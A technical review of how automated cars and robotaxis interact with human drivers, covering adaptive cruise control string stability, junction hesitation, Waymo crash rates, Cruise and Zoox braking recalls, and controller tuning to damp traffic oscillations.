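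Negative values of C were the most dangerous. The researchers describe an automated car with a negative C as trying to "pull" the driver behind it along, since it speeds up more aggressively when that driver lags. When the car slows down, the driver behind is still going faster, so the negative gain makes the car brake even harder, as if brake-checking the driver. Near the stability limit, this sometimes ended in a collision. At one setting the automated car's swings became extremely large, and at another it kept accelerating without braking.

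The researchers also estimated how each person drove from ten-second stretches of the recordings. The most common reaction time was about 0.6 seconds, including the computer's delay, but many were much longer. People reacted quickly when the car ahead braked and more slowly when the gap was large or the car was pulling away. They also responded somewhat differently when the same situation recurred. Even so, the settings that caused problems were close to the theoretical limit for an average driver with fixed gains and a fixed delay. In that theory, extra delay in the automated car narrows the range of safe gains more than the same delay in the human driver does.

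This experiment comes closest, of all the evidence on two-way reactions with people, to showing that swings grow. Large swings and collisions occurred near or beyond the gains at which swings grow in theory. However, Szaksz and colleagues did not report how much larger each slow swing was than the one before, and the changing target speed also contributed to the movement. They recommend avoiding negative values of C and setting both gains to about 0.5 per second, which is far below the limit for the fast oscillation.

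The drivers could not feel the car accelerate or brake, and nobody was at risk of injury, so people in real cars might react sooner or leave more space. Production ACC responds only to traffic ahead, so it does not form this loop. The loop would arise in a car designed to brake more gently when someone was close behind, or in one that received speed data from the cars following it.

### Misread pauses

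When a person and a car have to settle who goes first, a pause can mean "after you" or "I have not decided yet". *The Halting Problem*, a 2023 video study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examined such moments in 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. Enthusiasts had filmed the videos while riding in self-driving cars.

The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. The family took this as an invitation and began to cross, but then the car started to move and they jumped back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat lowered the window to apologise and told them it was a self-driving car.

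The car and the family each acted on a wrong or outdated reading of the other. The family had waved the car through, but after 11 seconds they reasonably concluded that it was not going to go. By the time it moved off, they had changed their plan. A shorter pause would have helped, even if it had led to the same decision.

The encounter contains a single reversal on each side, so it shows a misunderstanding rather than an oscillation. The study cannot be used to estimate how often such encounters happen, because people tend to post videos of striking moments and the researchers studied a limited number of scenes in depth. It is good evidence of how a pause can lead to misunderstanding, though the cars it covers are from several years ago.

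Brown (2024) argues in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain gives the same signal whether it is yielding, waiting or confused. Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed driverless shuttle buses in traffic, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that there is no "time-out mode" between people, so a vehicle that stops to show uncertainty can create a new problem. If others are making room, it should take the opportunity quickly.

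A more recent observation in the same Stockholm University article is closer to a real cycle. Brown has filmed self-driving cars at four-way junctions in the United States. They stop, take a very long time to decide, and sometimes start at the same moment as another car, then stop again. The other driver can't tell whether the car is going. The article gives no count of these events or of the attempts they usually take.

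Random timing and delayed detection are enough to make such false starts repeat. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two stopped cars each wait a random time of up to four seconds before starting, and that each takes one second to notice that the other has started. Both will start if their waiting times differ by less than a second, which happens 44% of the time. If they stop and repeat this process, the chance of three failed attempts in a row is about 8%. If each needs only half a second to notice, those figures fall to 23% and about 1%. Spreading the waits over eight seconds would help just as much, but the cars would wait longer on average.

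These false starts repeat without growing because each attempt is as likely to fail as the one before. Real drivers watch for small movements and remember who arrived first, so they do better than chance. A planner that committed to a safe choice would end the cycle sooner.

Both road users can also give way, so that neither moves. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, simulated two small single-passenger vehicles travelling together along a corridor with cones, each running its own planner. Under one rule, each planner predicted that the partner would take a contested gap and gave way, so both stalled. This rule produced 0.21 more stalls per run than one that led both planners to the same joint decision. With an uncertainty of 0.12, the increase could be due to chance, but stalls of this kind are what one would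 expect from the rule's design.

Old information also caused trouble in these simulations. Every late stop that Morales and Ferreri traced happened because the planners were using position and speed data a quarter of a second old. They also noticed that the drivers they had recorded decided sooner than the planners did who would go first. When that decision comes late, the other road user has less time to adapt to it, and both are more likely to correct at once.

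### Drivers facing a car that yields

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, June 2026) offers a way to measure one side of a two-way reaction. The study used data from 50 people who drove through a four-way junction in a virtual reality simulator. An automated car matched each driver's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, another never did, and a third decided with a neural network trained on data from pairs of human drivers.

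A response map is a formula that gives the driver's use of the pedals from the recent positions of both cars. Broaddus and colleagues fitted 31 maps, one for each combination of car, scenario and crossing order that had enough runs. They used three seconds of past movement and assumed a reaction time of half a second. In 19 of the maps, the driver braked as the automated car approached and accelerated when the way was clear, as expected.

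The driver's response depended on how the automated car behaved. In one scenario where the automated car crossed first, drivers braked for the yielding and neural-network versions but accelerated behind the version that never yielded, because it was soon out of the way. That version was easier to plan around, but this does not justify building a car that never yields.

Some runs suggest mutual hesitation. The car that always yielded still crossed first in 48 of the 199 runs that the paper lists for it, presumably because the human driver had held back too. It crossed first in 13 runs of the scenario with no clear right of way. The response map for those runs shows the driver accelerating early, then waiting and braking, and then accelerating again. The map averages a few runs and shows one interruption in acceleration, not a sustained oscillation.

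The maps are also fairly rough. Broaddus and colleagues report a mean squared error below 1 for all of them, out of a possible 4, and the two highest errors were 0.63 and 0.59. They measured pedal use on a scale from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted no pedal use would also have an error of at most 1.

To calculate whether a small hesitation grows with each exchange, an engineer would need to combine the driver's response map with the automated car's own rule and delay, much as Szaksz and colleagues did for speed. Broaddus and colleagues say that their maps allow such an analysis but leave it for future work. Only one of their three cars, the neural-network car, could change its decision to yield or go in response to the driver, so the other two would be of little use for this analysis. The result would also depend partly on the half-second reaction time, which is assumed rather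 than measured.

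## Whether nearby drivers respond with more erratic driving

An automated car that surges or hesitates might make the people around it drive erratically too, and their driving might then make the car surge or hesitate even more. For this to happen, five things have to be true:

1. The car's oscillation is large and slow enough for other drivers to notice.
2. Those drivers respond to it instead of letting their gap absorb it.
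3. They respond more strongly than they need to, or too late.
4. Their response affects other drivers or comes back to the automated car.
5. Long gaps, experience and traffic rules do not damp the oscillation.

If a robotaxi brakes hard even once and the driver behind brakes too late, the two vehicles can collide without any traffic oscillation.

### Whether other drivers notice

The people in Szaksz and colleagues' simulator ignored fast swings, which barely move a car. Slow swings are much easier to see because they move the car farther. Even if acceleration peaks at a gentle 0.5 m/s², a swing that repeats every 20 seconds moves the car 5 metres either side of where it would otherwise be.

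In the worked example of a line of ACC cars, the fastest-growing oscillations had periods of about 16 to 21 seconds. Drivers behind a string-unstable ACC car in dense traffic are therefore likely to notice its surges.

Robotaxis usually give other drivers less to react to because their speed is steadier. Lu, Tan and Zhang's *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior* uses recordings published by Waymo to compare people following Waymo cars with people following human drivers. It found that the Waymo cars' own speeds fluctuated less. This result describes ordinary driving, and a car that usually drives smoothly can still brake suddenly or make a false start at a junction.

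### People following an automated car

Most studies of people following automated cars have found that they drive at least as smoothly as they do behind human drivers. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews several of them. In a field experiment by Mahdinia and colleagues, nine people followed an automated car that either copied a human driver's speed pattern or used its own. When the car used its own pattern, traffic flow was more stable and the followers used less fuel. People followed an automated car in both cases, so its speed pattern probably mattered more than its appearance. The lead car stayed below 40 km/h, so the result may not apply to motorways.

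Zhao and colleagues found that people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. Zheng and colleagues' review includes a similar finding, that people's responses depended on how much they trusted automated cars, not on how the car drove. Some of what people do behind a robotaxi may therefore be unrelated to oscillation.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Rahmati and colleagues as evidence that people vary their speed more behind an automated car. But according to Chung and colleagues, a later analysis of the same data found that drivers behaved more predictably behind one.

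Recordings from public roads cover far more drivers than these experiments do. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing the Road*, compared 229 highway recordings of a person following a Waymo car with 1,246 of a person following another human driver. At low speeds, people followed the Waymo cars more closely than they followed human drivers. At 20 km/h, the fitted lines give a gap of about 8 metres behind a Waymo car and 10 metres behind a human driver. Above 103 km/h, people left the Waymo cars more room.

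According to that paper's abstract, followers' speeds varied more behind Waymo cars at high speed, but according to its results section, they varied less whenever the car ahead was going faster than 43 km/h. The published coefficients support the results section. They match the paper's findings on gaps only if the Waymo group is the baseline, and in that case the people behind Waymo cars had the steadier speeds.

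Lu and colleagues also found steadier driving behind Waymo cars, with no change in safety. They attribute the improvement mainly to the Waymo cars' own steadier speeds. Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, fitted a standard driver model to Waymo recordings and found that the model's settings were significantly different for people behind automated cars. This difference does not by itself mean that those people drove more erratically.

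If people drive smoothly because the robotaxi ahead does, these recordings provide little evidence about how they would drive behind one that oscillates. Waymo may also have changed its software while it was collecting the data. Chung and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about traffic from one of the Waymo datasets because it contains inaccuracies.

### Whether people overreact

Human drivers usually amplify waves when following other human drivers, as the road tests showed, so an oscillation can grow even if people treat automated cars no differently. The evidence suggests that people respond less strongly to automated cars, which weakens the escalation argument.

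Lu and colleagues found that drivers behind Waymo cars followed in the same basic way as usual but were less sensitive to deceleration. In theory, that should dampen small disturbances. The average driver in the 1958 General Motors model was only slightly above the stability limit. A driver with the same delay and a 15% lower gain would be just below it, where small waves shrink.

A weaker response is a disadvantage when the car ahead brakes hard. Huang and colleagues found that above 38 km/h, people driving behind Waymo cars had less time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). They suggest that people have trouble anticipating a Waymo car's speed changes at high speeds. That would make a late response more likely, even if people's speeds vary less overall.

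The short gaps at low speed also leave less room for a late response. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 20 km/h brakes to a stop, and the driver behind brakes just as hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by the 8.3 metres that the following car covers during the delay. A 10-metre gap would leave nearly 2 metres, while the 8-metre gap that people typically left behind Waymo cars would leave nothing.

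*OpenACC. An open database of car-following experiments* reports that drivers vary greatly in their gaps, response times and braking. It is therefore only limited reassurance if the average driver responds calmly to a robotaxi, because a single driver who responds late can cause a crash.

### Cutting in, overtaking and testing the car

Drivers can also respond to an automated car by cutting in closer ahead of it. Alhuraish and colleagues used Waymo recordings to compare 706 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of Waymo cars and 9.6 metres ahead of human drivers. Among cases with similar speeds, the difference was still nearly 2 metres.

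Some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they expect to give way, and others may have learned that it brakes reliably and adjusted their idea of a safe gap. The recordings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The cut-ins were also less aggressive than the gaps suggest. In 91% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, the other car was going at least as fast, so the gap was not closing. A faster car in front is pulling away, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe the larger speed difference as drivers approaching the robotaxi faster. Gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of Waymo cars (9%) than ahead of human drivers (14%).

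The gap measurements call for caution. The median smallest distance during a cut-in ahead of a Waymo car was 12.1 metres, longer than the median gap at the moment of entry. That should be impossible if both figures are bumper-to-bumper distances, as the paper defines them. One of them may instead be the distance between the cars' centres.

A cut-in can still pass a disturbance back along the lane. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. If drivers kept cutting in as the robotaxi restored its gap, the cars behind it would face a series of small slowdowns. The study does not establish that robotaxis attract more cut-ins. Human drivers experienced 4.5 times as many in total, but that total covers every other car within 75 metres of the Waymo.

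Drivers seem to be cautious when overtaking automated cars. Huang and colleagues reported that, in a small set of highway recordings, 37 drivers passing a Waymo car left an average of 0.78 metres more sideways room than 26 drivers passing a human-driven car. They did not study people who overtook after waiting behind a hesitant robotaxi on a city street, where frustration seems more likely.

Frustration is a plausible cause of honking and risky overtaking, but these studies did not measure it. Position recordings do not capture honking or drivers' moods, and Huang and colleagues could not ask the drivers why they behaved as they did. The recordings also cannot show whether someone who brakes in front of a robotaxi or steps towards it is doing so just to see how it will react. Such deliberate testing could produce several rounds of braking, although the person would be choosing to continue.

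### Whether drivers adapt over time

Drivers' experience with automated vehicles could make an oscillation smaller or larger. A driver who learns that a robotaxi often stops early can leave a longer gap, but one who learns that it always gives way can push in ahead of it.

Theoretical predictions conflict. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Millard-Ball's game-theory argument that if automated cars always yield, other road users will do best by taking the gap every time. Many more people would then force robotaxis to brake. Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes and found that cooperation increased over time, whatever the share of automated cars.

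The study's simulation drew on 7,636 real lane changes. The study classed drivers' behaviour as cooperative or uncooperative, then estimated what each side gained from each choice. Waymo cars were classed as cooperative more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes and when another car moved in ahead of them. The estimated payoffs created a social dilemma, in which cooperating helps overall but leaves a driver open to exploitation, in about 4% of events for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind it.

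Neither prediction comes from observing the same drivers as they share the road with robotaxis for months. The simulation relies on payoffs from recordings made when robotaxis were still fairly new to most people. What drivers learn about robotaxis may also become outdated, because a software update can change how every car in a fleet brakes.

### Recalls for unexpected braking

The US investigations of Cruise and Zoox document robotaxis braking in ways that contributed to crashes. The US regulator began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the regulator had received three reports of rear-end crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver at the wheel.

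NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the case, counted 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The agency selected events by measures such as deceleration, so the count includes appropriate braking. It gave no mileage, so the figures cannot provide a per-mile rate to compare with human drivers.

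Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024, having already updated it. The company gave three possible causes of the unexpected braking: wrong predictions of where a close follower was about to go, less precise sensing at very short range, and mistaken responses to a risk ahead. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary. Cruise had told the regulator that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the recall report gives no figures for that comparison.

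The case of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was smaller. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the company's cars contributed to four collisions, all of which involved vulnerable road users and three of which caused injuries. Zoox finished updating the software in November 2024 and recalled it in 258 vehicles in March 2025.

Zoox's chronology describes two of the crashes, which both happened in April 2024 and involved test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, just as the Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Zoox reported no further cases of either fault.

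Reports in September 2026 of injured test drivers concern people inside the automated cars, not nearby drivers. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox cars during 2024 and 2025. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported 11 injuries in 2025 at Transdev, which employs Waymo's test drivers. These articles and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* all retell a TechCrunch investigation of 27 August, so they do not independently confirm one another. TechCrunch had examined injury data from the US workplace safety regulator.

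The injured people were inside the cars, and their whiplash and sprains are evidence that some braking was violent. Mogg reports that at least three of the braking events had no clear explanation. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, well after the recall. Both companies replied that their fleets had driven millions of test miles. The reports don't show how the drivers behind responded.

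### Rear-end crashes compared with human drivers

If robotaxis brake in ways that the drivers behind them cannot handle, those drivers should rear-end them unusually often, and they appear to. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) identified 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. In 13 of them, or 20%, another driver rear-ended the Waymo in a two-vehicle crash. The corresponding share for human drivers was 11%.

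That comparison is misleading because Waymo cars have far fewer crashes of other kinds, which raises the share of the remaining kinds. Teoh and colleagues also calculated crashes per million miles, using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas. They excluded motorways.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
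|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| The car hits the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

Drivers hit Waymo cars from behind about 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The comparison probably favours human drivers somewhat, because it includes Waymo crashes that people might never have reported. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads might explain part of Waymo's lower rate, but there was no mileage data by speed limit to adjust for this.

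A larger sample could soon narrow the interval. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a total of 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo by the end of 2025, more than three times the distance in this comparison.

Crash shares can be calculated without mileage, so they can cover companies that do not publish it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Driverless cars from all operators hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has one car in each position. The low ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely hit others, that others often hit them, or both. Teoh and colleagues' rates suggest that, for Waymo, the main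 reason is that its cars rarely hit others.

Jang finds no sign that abrupt braking makes other drivers hit automated cars more often. The automated cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, because a car hit while braking suddenly is often still moving. A better test would compare how hard each car was braking in the seconds before impact.

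Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 robotaxi crashes involving an injury or an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Another driver's mistake does not show whether the robotaxi's braking also contributed to the crash.

The crash rates suggest that Waymo's braking does not cause more rear-end crashes than human driving does. They do not show whether the same is true of Cruise or Zoox, whose recalls involved specific braking faults and whose mileage was not available for the comparison.

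### One crash or several rounds

In the crashes that Cruise and Zoox describe in detail, the robotaxi braked and someone behind could not stop or steer away in time. Neither company describes escalation in these crashes, meaning a later round of braking, swerving or hesitation that was larger than the one before.

Escalation could begin when a car brakes because someone is closing in from behind. Braking makes that person close in faster, which could prompt even harder braking. In Szaksz and colleagues' simulator, the automated cars with a negative gain on the follower's speed had the same fault. In the real crashes, the cars collided before the cycle could repeat.

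Most oscillations passed back and forth between an automated car and the driver behind it should fade. In Szaksz and colleagues' driver model, the following driver reproduces less than 60% of the amplitude of an oscillation that repeats every seven seconds. For this feedback to make the oscillation grow, the automated car would have to respond to the follower's oscillation with one about 1.7 times as large, and at the right moment in the cycle. An ordinary ACC car does not respond to the driver behind it this way.

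Escalation along a line of cars is better established, since the road tests measured it behind ACC cars, though not behind robotaxis.

The lack of recorded escalation around robotaxis is only moderate evidence that it is rare. The Waymo recordings in these studies last 9 to 20 seconds, long enough to capture a few false starts at a junction but only about one cycle of a slow motorway surge. Crash reports concentrate on the moments before impact and omit exchanges that end without contact. Researchers could test for escalation directly by making an automated car oscillate in front of human drivers on a test track, letting it respond to them, and measuring whether each swing is larger than the last.

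## Tuning speed and gap control to stop oscillation

Most production ACC cars amplify slow waves because they respond too weakly, or too late, for the gap they keep. Designers can lengthen the gap, strengthen the response, reduce the delay, compensate for it with prediction, or give the car more information about the traffic around it.

### A longer time gap

A longer time gap reduces the distance that a car has to recover after it slows late. If traffic slows by 5 metres per second, the target gap shrinks by 5 metres at a time gap of one second and by 10 metres at two seconds. The gap can shrink by that much without the car having to correct it.

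Tuning the controller to stop oscillation reduces road capacity. In *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) built an average ACC controller from published measurements of production cars. It has a gap gain k1 of 0.13, a speed-difference gain k2 of 0.4 and a time gap of 1.75 seconds, and its information about the car ahead is 0.75 seconds old. In steady traffic at 100 km/h, a lane of these cars could carry about 1,800 an hour.

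That line would be string unstable. The left side of the stability condition is 1.8. The right side rises from 2 to 2 · (1 + k1 · T · τ + k2 · τ), or about 2.9, because the controller compares old information about the car ahead with its own current speed. With the same gains, damping slow waves would require a time gap of about 2.7 seconds, which would cut the lane's capacity by a third, to about 1,200 cars an hour. Real traffic would lose less, since waves also reduce capacity, as the Hungarian tests found. But other drivers are more likely to cut into long gaps, and each cut-in makes the car slow down again.

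### Choosing the gains

Most production cars have room to raise both gains, as long as k2 + k1 · T stays within the ceiling of 1/(2τ) that delay sets. If B stands for that sum, the condition for slow waves becomes

2 · T · B − k1 · T² ≥ 2

For a given B, raising the gap gain makes the condition harder to meet, because the speed-difference gain adds twice as much stability as the gap gain for the same share of the limit on B. With a delay of 0.6 seconds and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, B can be at most 0.83, so the gap gain can be at most about 0.22.

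A gap gain close to zero makes the car slow to correct gap errors. With k1 at 0.03, k2 at 0.5 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a gap error takes about 16 seconds to shrink by 63%. After a cut-in, the car would follow too closely for more than 15 seconds. A high gain on speed difference also passes more sensor noise to the throttle and brakes.

Donà and colleagues calculated the largest amplification for a wide range of gain pairs, using the same 0.75-second delay. None of the pairs made a line of vehicles string-stable at a time gap shorter than 1.4 seconds, which they give as the average for human drivers. With those gains and that delay, a designer who wants stability at shorter gaps has to change something else.

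### Faster throttle and brake control

In most calculations, researchers assume that the low-level controller, which works the throttle and brakes in an ACC system, produces the planned speed or acceleration perfectly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Significance of low-level control to string stability under adaptive cruise control* that this assumption explains why string-stable settings are easy to find in theory but rare in production cars.

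The researchers studied openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that runs on a plug-in device and overrides a car's own adaptive cruise control. Its planner updates 20 times a second and its low-level controller 100 times. The low-level controller adds a term proportional to the current speed error to an integral term, which builds up while the error lasts. Some versions also pass the planner's target acceleration straight to the throttle and brakes.

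The integral term corrects lasting errors, such as a shortage of power on a hill, but it can also cause overshoot. If the car is slow to catch up with an accelerating leader, the term keeps growing and still adds acceleration when the car reaches the leader's speed. In one recorded drive, the car overshot while the integral term was large and the other terms were near zero or already negative. A faster controller keeps the speed error small, so the integral term grows less.

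For the road test, Zhou and colleagues ran openpilot on a 2019 Honda Civic behind a human driver on a winding road. They compared two low-level controllers under the same planner. The proportional term in the faster controller produced about 3.3 times as much throttle or braking for the same speed error. The Civic damped the leader's speed changes with the faster controller but amplified them with the slower one.

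This is good evidence that retuning the low-level controller can make a car damp speed oscillations it previously amplified, without new sensors. But the test had only one following car, the leader did not repeat the same speed pattern in both drives, and the drives may have been too short to include the slowest waves. The test also used openpilot, not Honda's own ACC.

In the analysis of simple linear planners, slow low-level control amplified slow oscillations but helped to damp fast ones. Zhou and colleagues still recommend fast control because large traffic waves are usually slow. Its main drawback is discomfort, since quick corrections feel abrupt. The researchers suggest raising the gains step by step in simulation until a line of cars is string stable, then testing on the road for comfort and for how the cars handle hills and sudden disturbances.

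Retuning cannot remove dead time in the hardware. On a Toyota RAV4, the delay between a command and the car's acceleration reached 0.7 seconds, while researchers usually assume 0.2 to 0.5 seconds in simulations. The car also accelerated less than commanded when climbing, which has the same effect as a slow controller and may partly explain why the Hungarian line amplified waves on slopes. Electric motors respond faster than engines. From earlier tests, Ciuffo and colleagues had the impression that electric cars performed better, but they had too few to be sure.

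### Predicting past the delay

A predictor keeps a record of commands that have not yet taken effect, calculates what the car's speed and gap will be once they have, and responds to those predicted values. Similarly, a person adjusting a shower who knows how long the pipe is can allow for the hot water already in it and stop turning the tap early.

Suppose the dead time is 0.7 seconds and the controller has been commanding 2 m/s² of braking for at least that long. The car will lose another 1.4 metres per second whatever the controller does next. Without a predictor, the controller responds to the current, higher speed and commands more braking than necessary.

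The prediction also depends on what the car ahead will do. *Robust String Stability and Safety of CTH Predictor-Feedback CACC* (Bekiaris-Liberis, 2023) analyses a design in which each car sends its commanded acceleration by radio to the car behind. The leader's dead time helps the car behind predict its speed, because the leader's commands from the last 0.7 seconds determine its speed over the next 0.7 seconds. With accurate information, the line is string stable at a time gap of 0.75 seconds, barely longer than the delay. The guarantee for an ordinary controller would require a gap of more than 1.4 seconds.

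If the predictor is set to too short a delay, it leaves out some of the braking still to come. In the example above, a predictor set to 0.5 seconds would predict a loss of only 1 metre per second instead of 1.4, and the car would brake again for part of the difference. A predictor set to 0.9 seconds would include some braking that has already happened.

Bekiaris-Liberis calculated the effect of assuming the wrong delay when the true delay was 0.7 seconds. Oscillations did not grow from car to car for assumed delays between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds. However, in a simulation of five cars, the followers overshot and oscillated with a wrong assumed delay but not with the correct one. Even with the wrong delay, the squared gap error, totaled over time, did not grow from car to car. These results come from theory and simulation with identical cars, and a real car's delay changes with speed, slope and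 whether it is using the engine or the brakes.

Without radio, the predictor has to estimate the leader's acceleration. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² during a 0.7-second delay, the prediction could be wrong by 4.2 m/s in speed and 1.5 m in gap. *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances* (Zhao and Yu, 2023) assumes limits on the leader's acceleration and keeps the car safe in the worst case within them. This protects against a collision, but the car has to allow for hard braking that usually doesn't happen.

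### More information about the cars ahead

Radar can sometimes detect a vehicle hidden by the car in front, because some of its signal reflects off the road and other surfaces and reaches that vehicle. When Donà and colleagues tested a 2021 Tesla Model 3 at 110 km/h, it began slowing for the second car ahead even though the car between them reacted very late. They judged that Tesla had tuned this response mainly for safety.

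They then calculated what the same information could do for string stability. Their controller adds a second copy of the usual ACC response, aimed at the second car ahead and at twice the normal gap, with a weight w between 0 and 1. If every car in a line does this, the left side of the condition for slow waves becomes

(1 + 4w) · k1 · T² + 2 · (1 + 2w) · k2 · T

The table applies this to their average controller, which has a time gap of 1.75 seconds and a delay of 0.75 seconds. Delay raises the value needed by an amount that depends on the gains.

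| Controller | Left side of the condition | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to one car ahead | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Responds to one car ahead, both gains 50% higher | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Responds to two cars ahead, w = 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Only the controller that responds to two cars ahead passes the test. Rothery found little benefit from responding to a second car in the 1958 model, but the drivers in that model already respond too strongly for their delay, and a second response adds to that. Most ACC cars respond too weakly.

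A designer can instead use the improvement to shorten the time gap and raise capacity, but a shorter gap gives up some of the reduction in wave amplification. At a time gap of about 1.05 seconds, the two-car controller amplifies waves no more than the original did at 1.75 seconds, and the theoretical capacity of a lane rises from about 1,800 to 2,700 cars an hour. Waves would still grow at the shorter gap, however, because the original controller was string unstable.

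A car's gap also comes to depend on the time gap the car ahead keeps. With w at 0.5, if the car ahead lengthens its time gap by one second, the car behind ends up following about a third of a second closer.

Donà and colleagues also ran 9,600 simulations of 14 cars following recorded speed patterns, with random gains, delays and sensor noise. About 60% of the cars had to use the two-car controller to keep a disturbance from being larger at the end of the line than at the start. Smaller shares still reduced the growth and the number of crashes, though the simulated cars had no automatic emergency braking. Nobody had measured how accurately radar tracks the second car, so the researchers assumed values for the noise and delay in that signal.

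Radio can transmit information that radar can't detect, such as the lead car's braking command before its speed changes. Ciuffo and colleagues cite a 2014 test by Milanés and Shladover in which a line of production ACC cars was string unstable and radio links between the cars solved the problem. The main obstacle is that both cars need compatible equipment, and few cars have it. Donà and colleagues also list privacy, missing infrastructure, a lack of common standards and the risk of cyberattack.

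### Taking the car behind into account

Berthold Horn of MIT proposed that a car should respond equally to the cars ahead and behind, which he calls bilateral control. A simple version is

acceleration = k · (gap ahead − gap behind) + c · (leader's speed + follower's speed − 2 · own speed)

The car tries to stay midway between its neighbours, as if springs and shock absorbers joined it to both. When the car ahead brakes, the gap ahead shrinks and the car slows. This shrinks the gap behind, which limits how hard the car brakes. The disturbance therefore spreads in both directions, whereas in ordinary following each car passes its whole correction backwards. The controller's speed terms damp the disturbance at every car.

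Wang, Horn and Strang found in theory and simulation that this control can avoid instability (*Eigenvalue and Eigenvector Analysis of Stability for a Line of Traffic*). In a long line without delay where every car uses the rule, with k and c both at 0.2, an oscillation with a period of 21 seconds shrinks by an estimated 10% per car. In the worked example of ACC with the same gains, it grew by 12%.

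The rule would be harder to use in mixed traffic. It has no time gap of its own, so a tailgater 10 metres behind would make the car close to within 10 metres of the one ahead. A real design would need a minimum gap that overrides the rule. Responding to two neighbours also doubles the gain on the car's own speed, which reduces the delay it can tolerate, and creates a feedback loop with the driver behind like the one in the 2025 simulator study.

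MIT CSAIL's *Driver-Friendly Bilateral Control for Suppressing Traffic Instabilities* lists two questions for the group's research: what share of cars would need the system for traffic to improve noticeably, and how to make it acceptable to drivers. Passengers may well dislike a car that speeds up because someone is close behind.

Zhao and Yu point out that an automated car's controller may cause rear-end collisions if it is designed only to stabilise traffic. They add a filter that changes the controller's command as little as possible, and only when the automated car or a driver behind it would otherwise have too short a time gap. The filter prevented collisions in two simulated scenarios.

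### How many human drivers one car can calm

An automated car shrinks a wave only once, but every human driver behind it may enlarge the wave again, as in the ring-road calculation. The car can offset fewer drivers if they react with a delay. Suppose the car reduces a wave to 40% of its size, and the drivers behind amplify it as much as the ACC cars in the worked example. The car can offset eight drivers if they react without delay, but only four if their delay is half a second. Automated cars would then have to make up a fifth of the traffic instead of a ninth.

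The gap ahead limits how much a car can damp the wave, because the gap has to absorb the speed changes that the car smooths out. If the leader's speed swings by 5 metres per second either side of its average every 60 seconds, and the follower holds that average speed, the gap between them varies by 48 metres either way. The follower might hit the leader when the gap is shortest, and other drivers would move in when it is longest.

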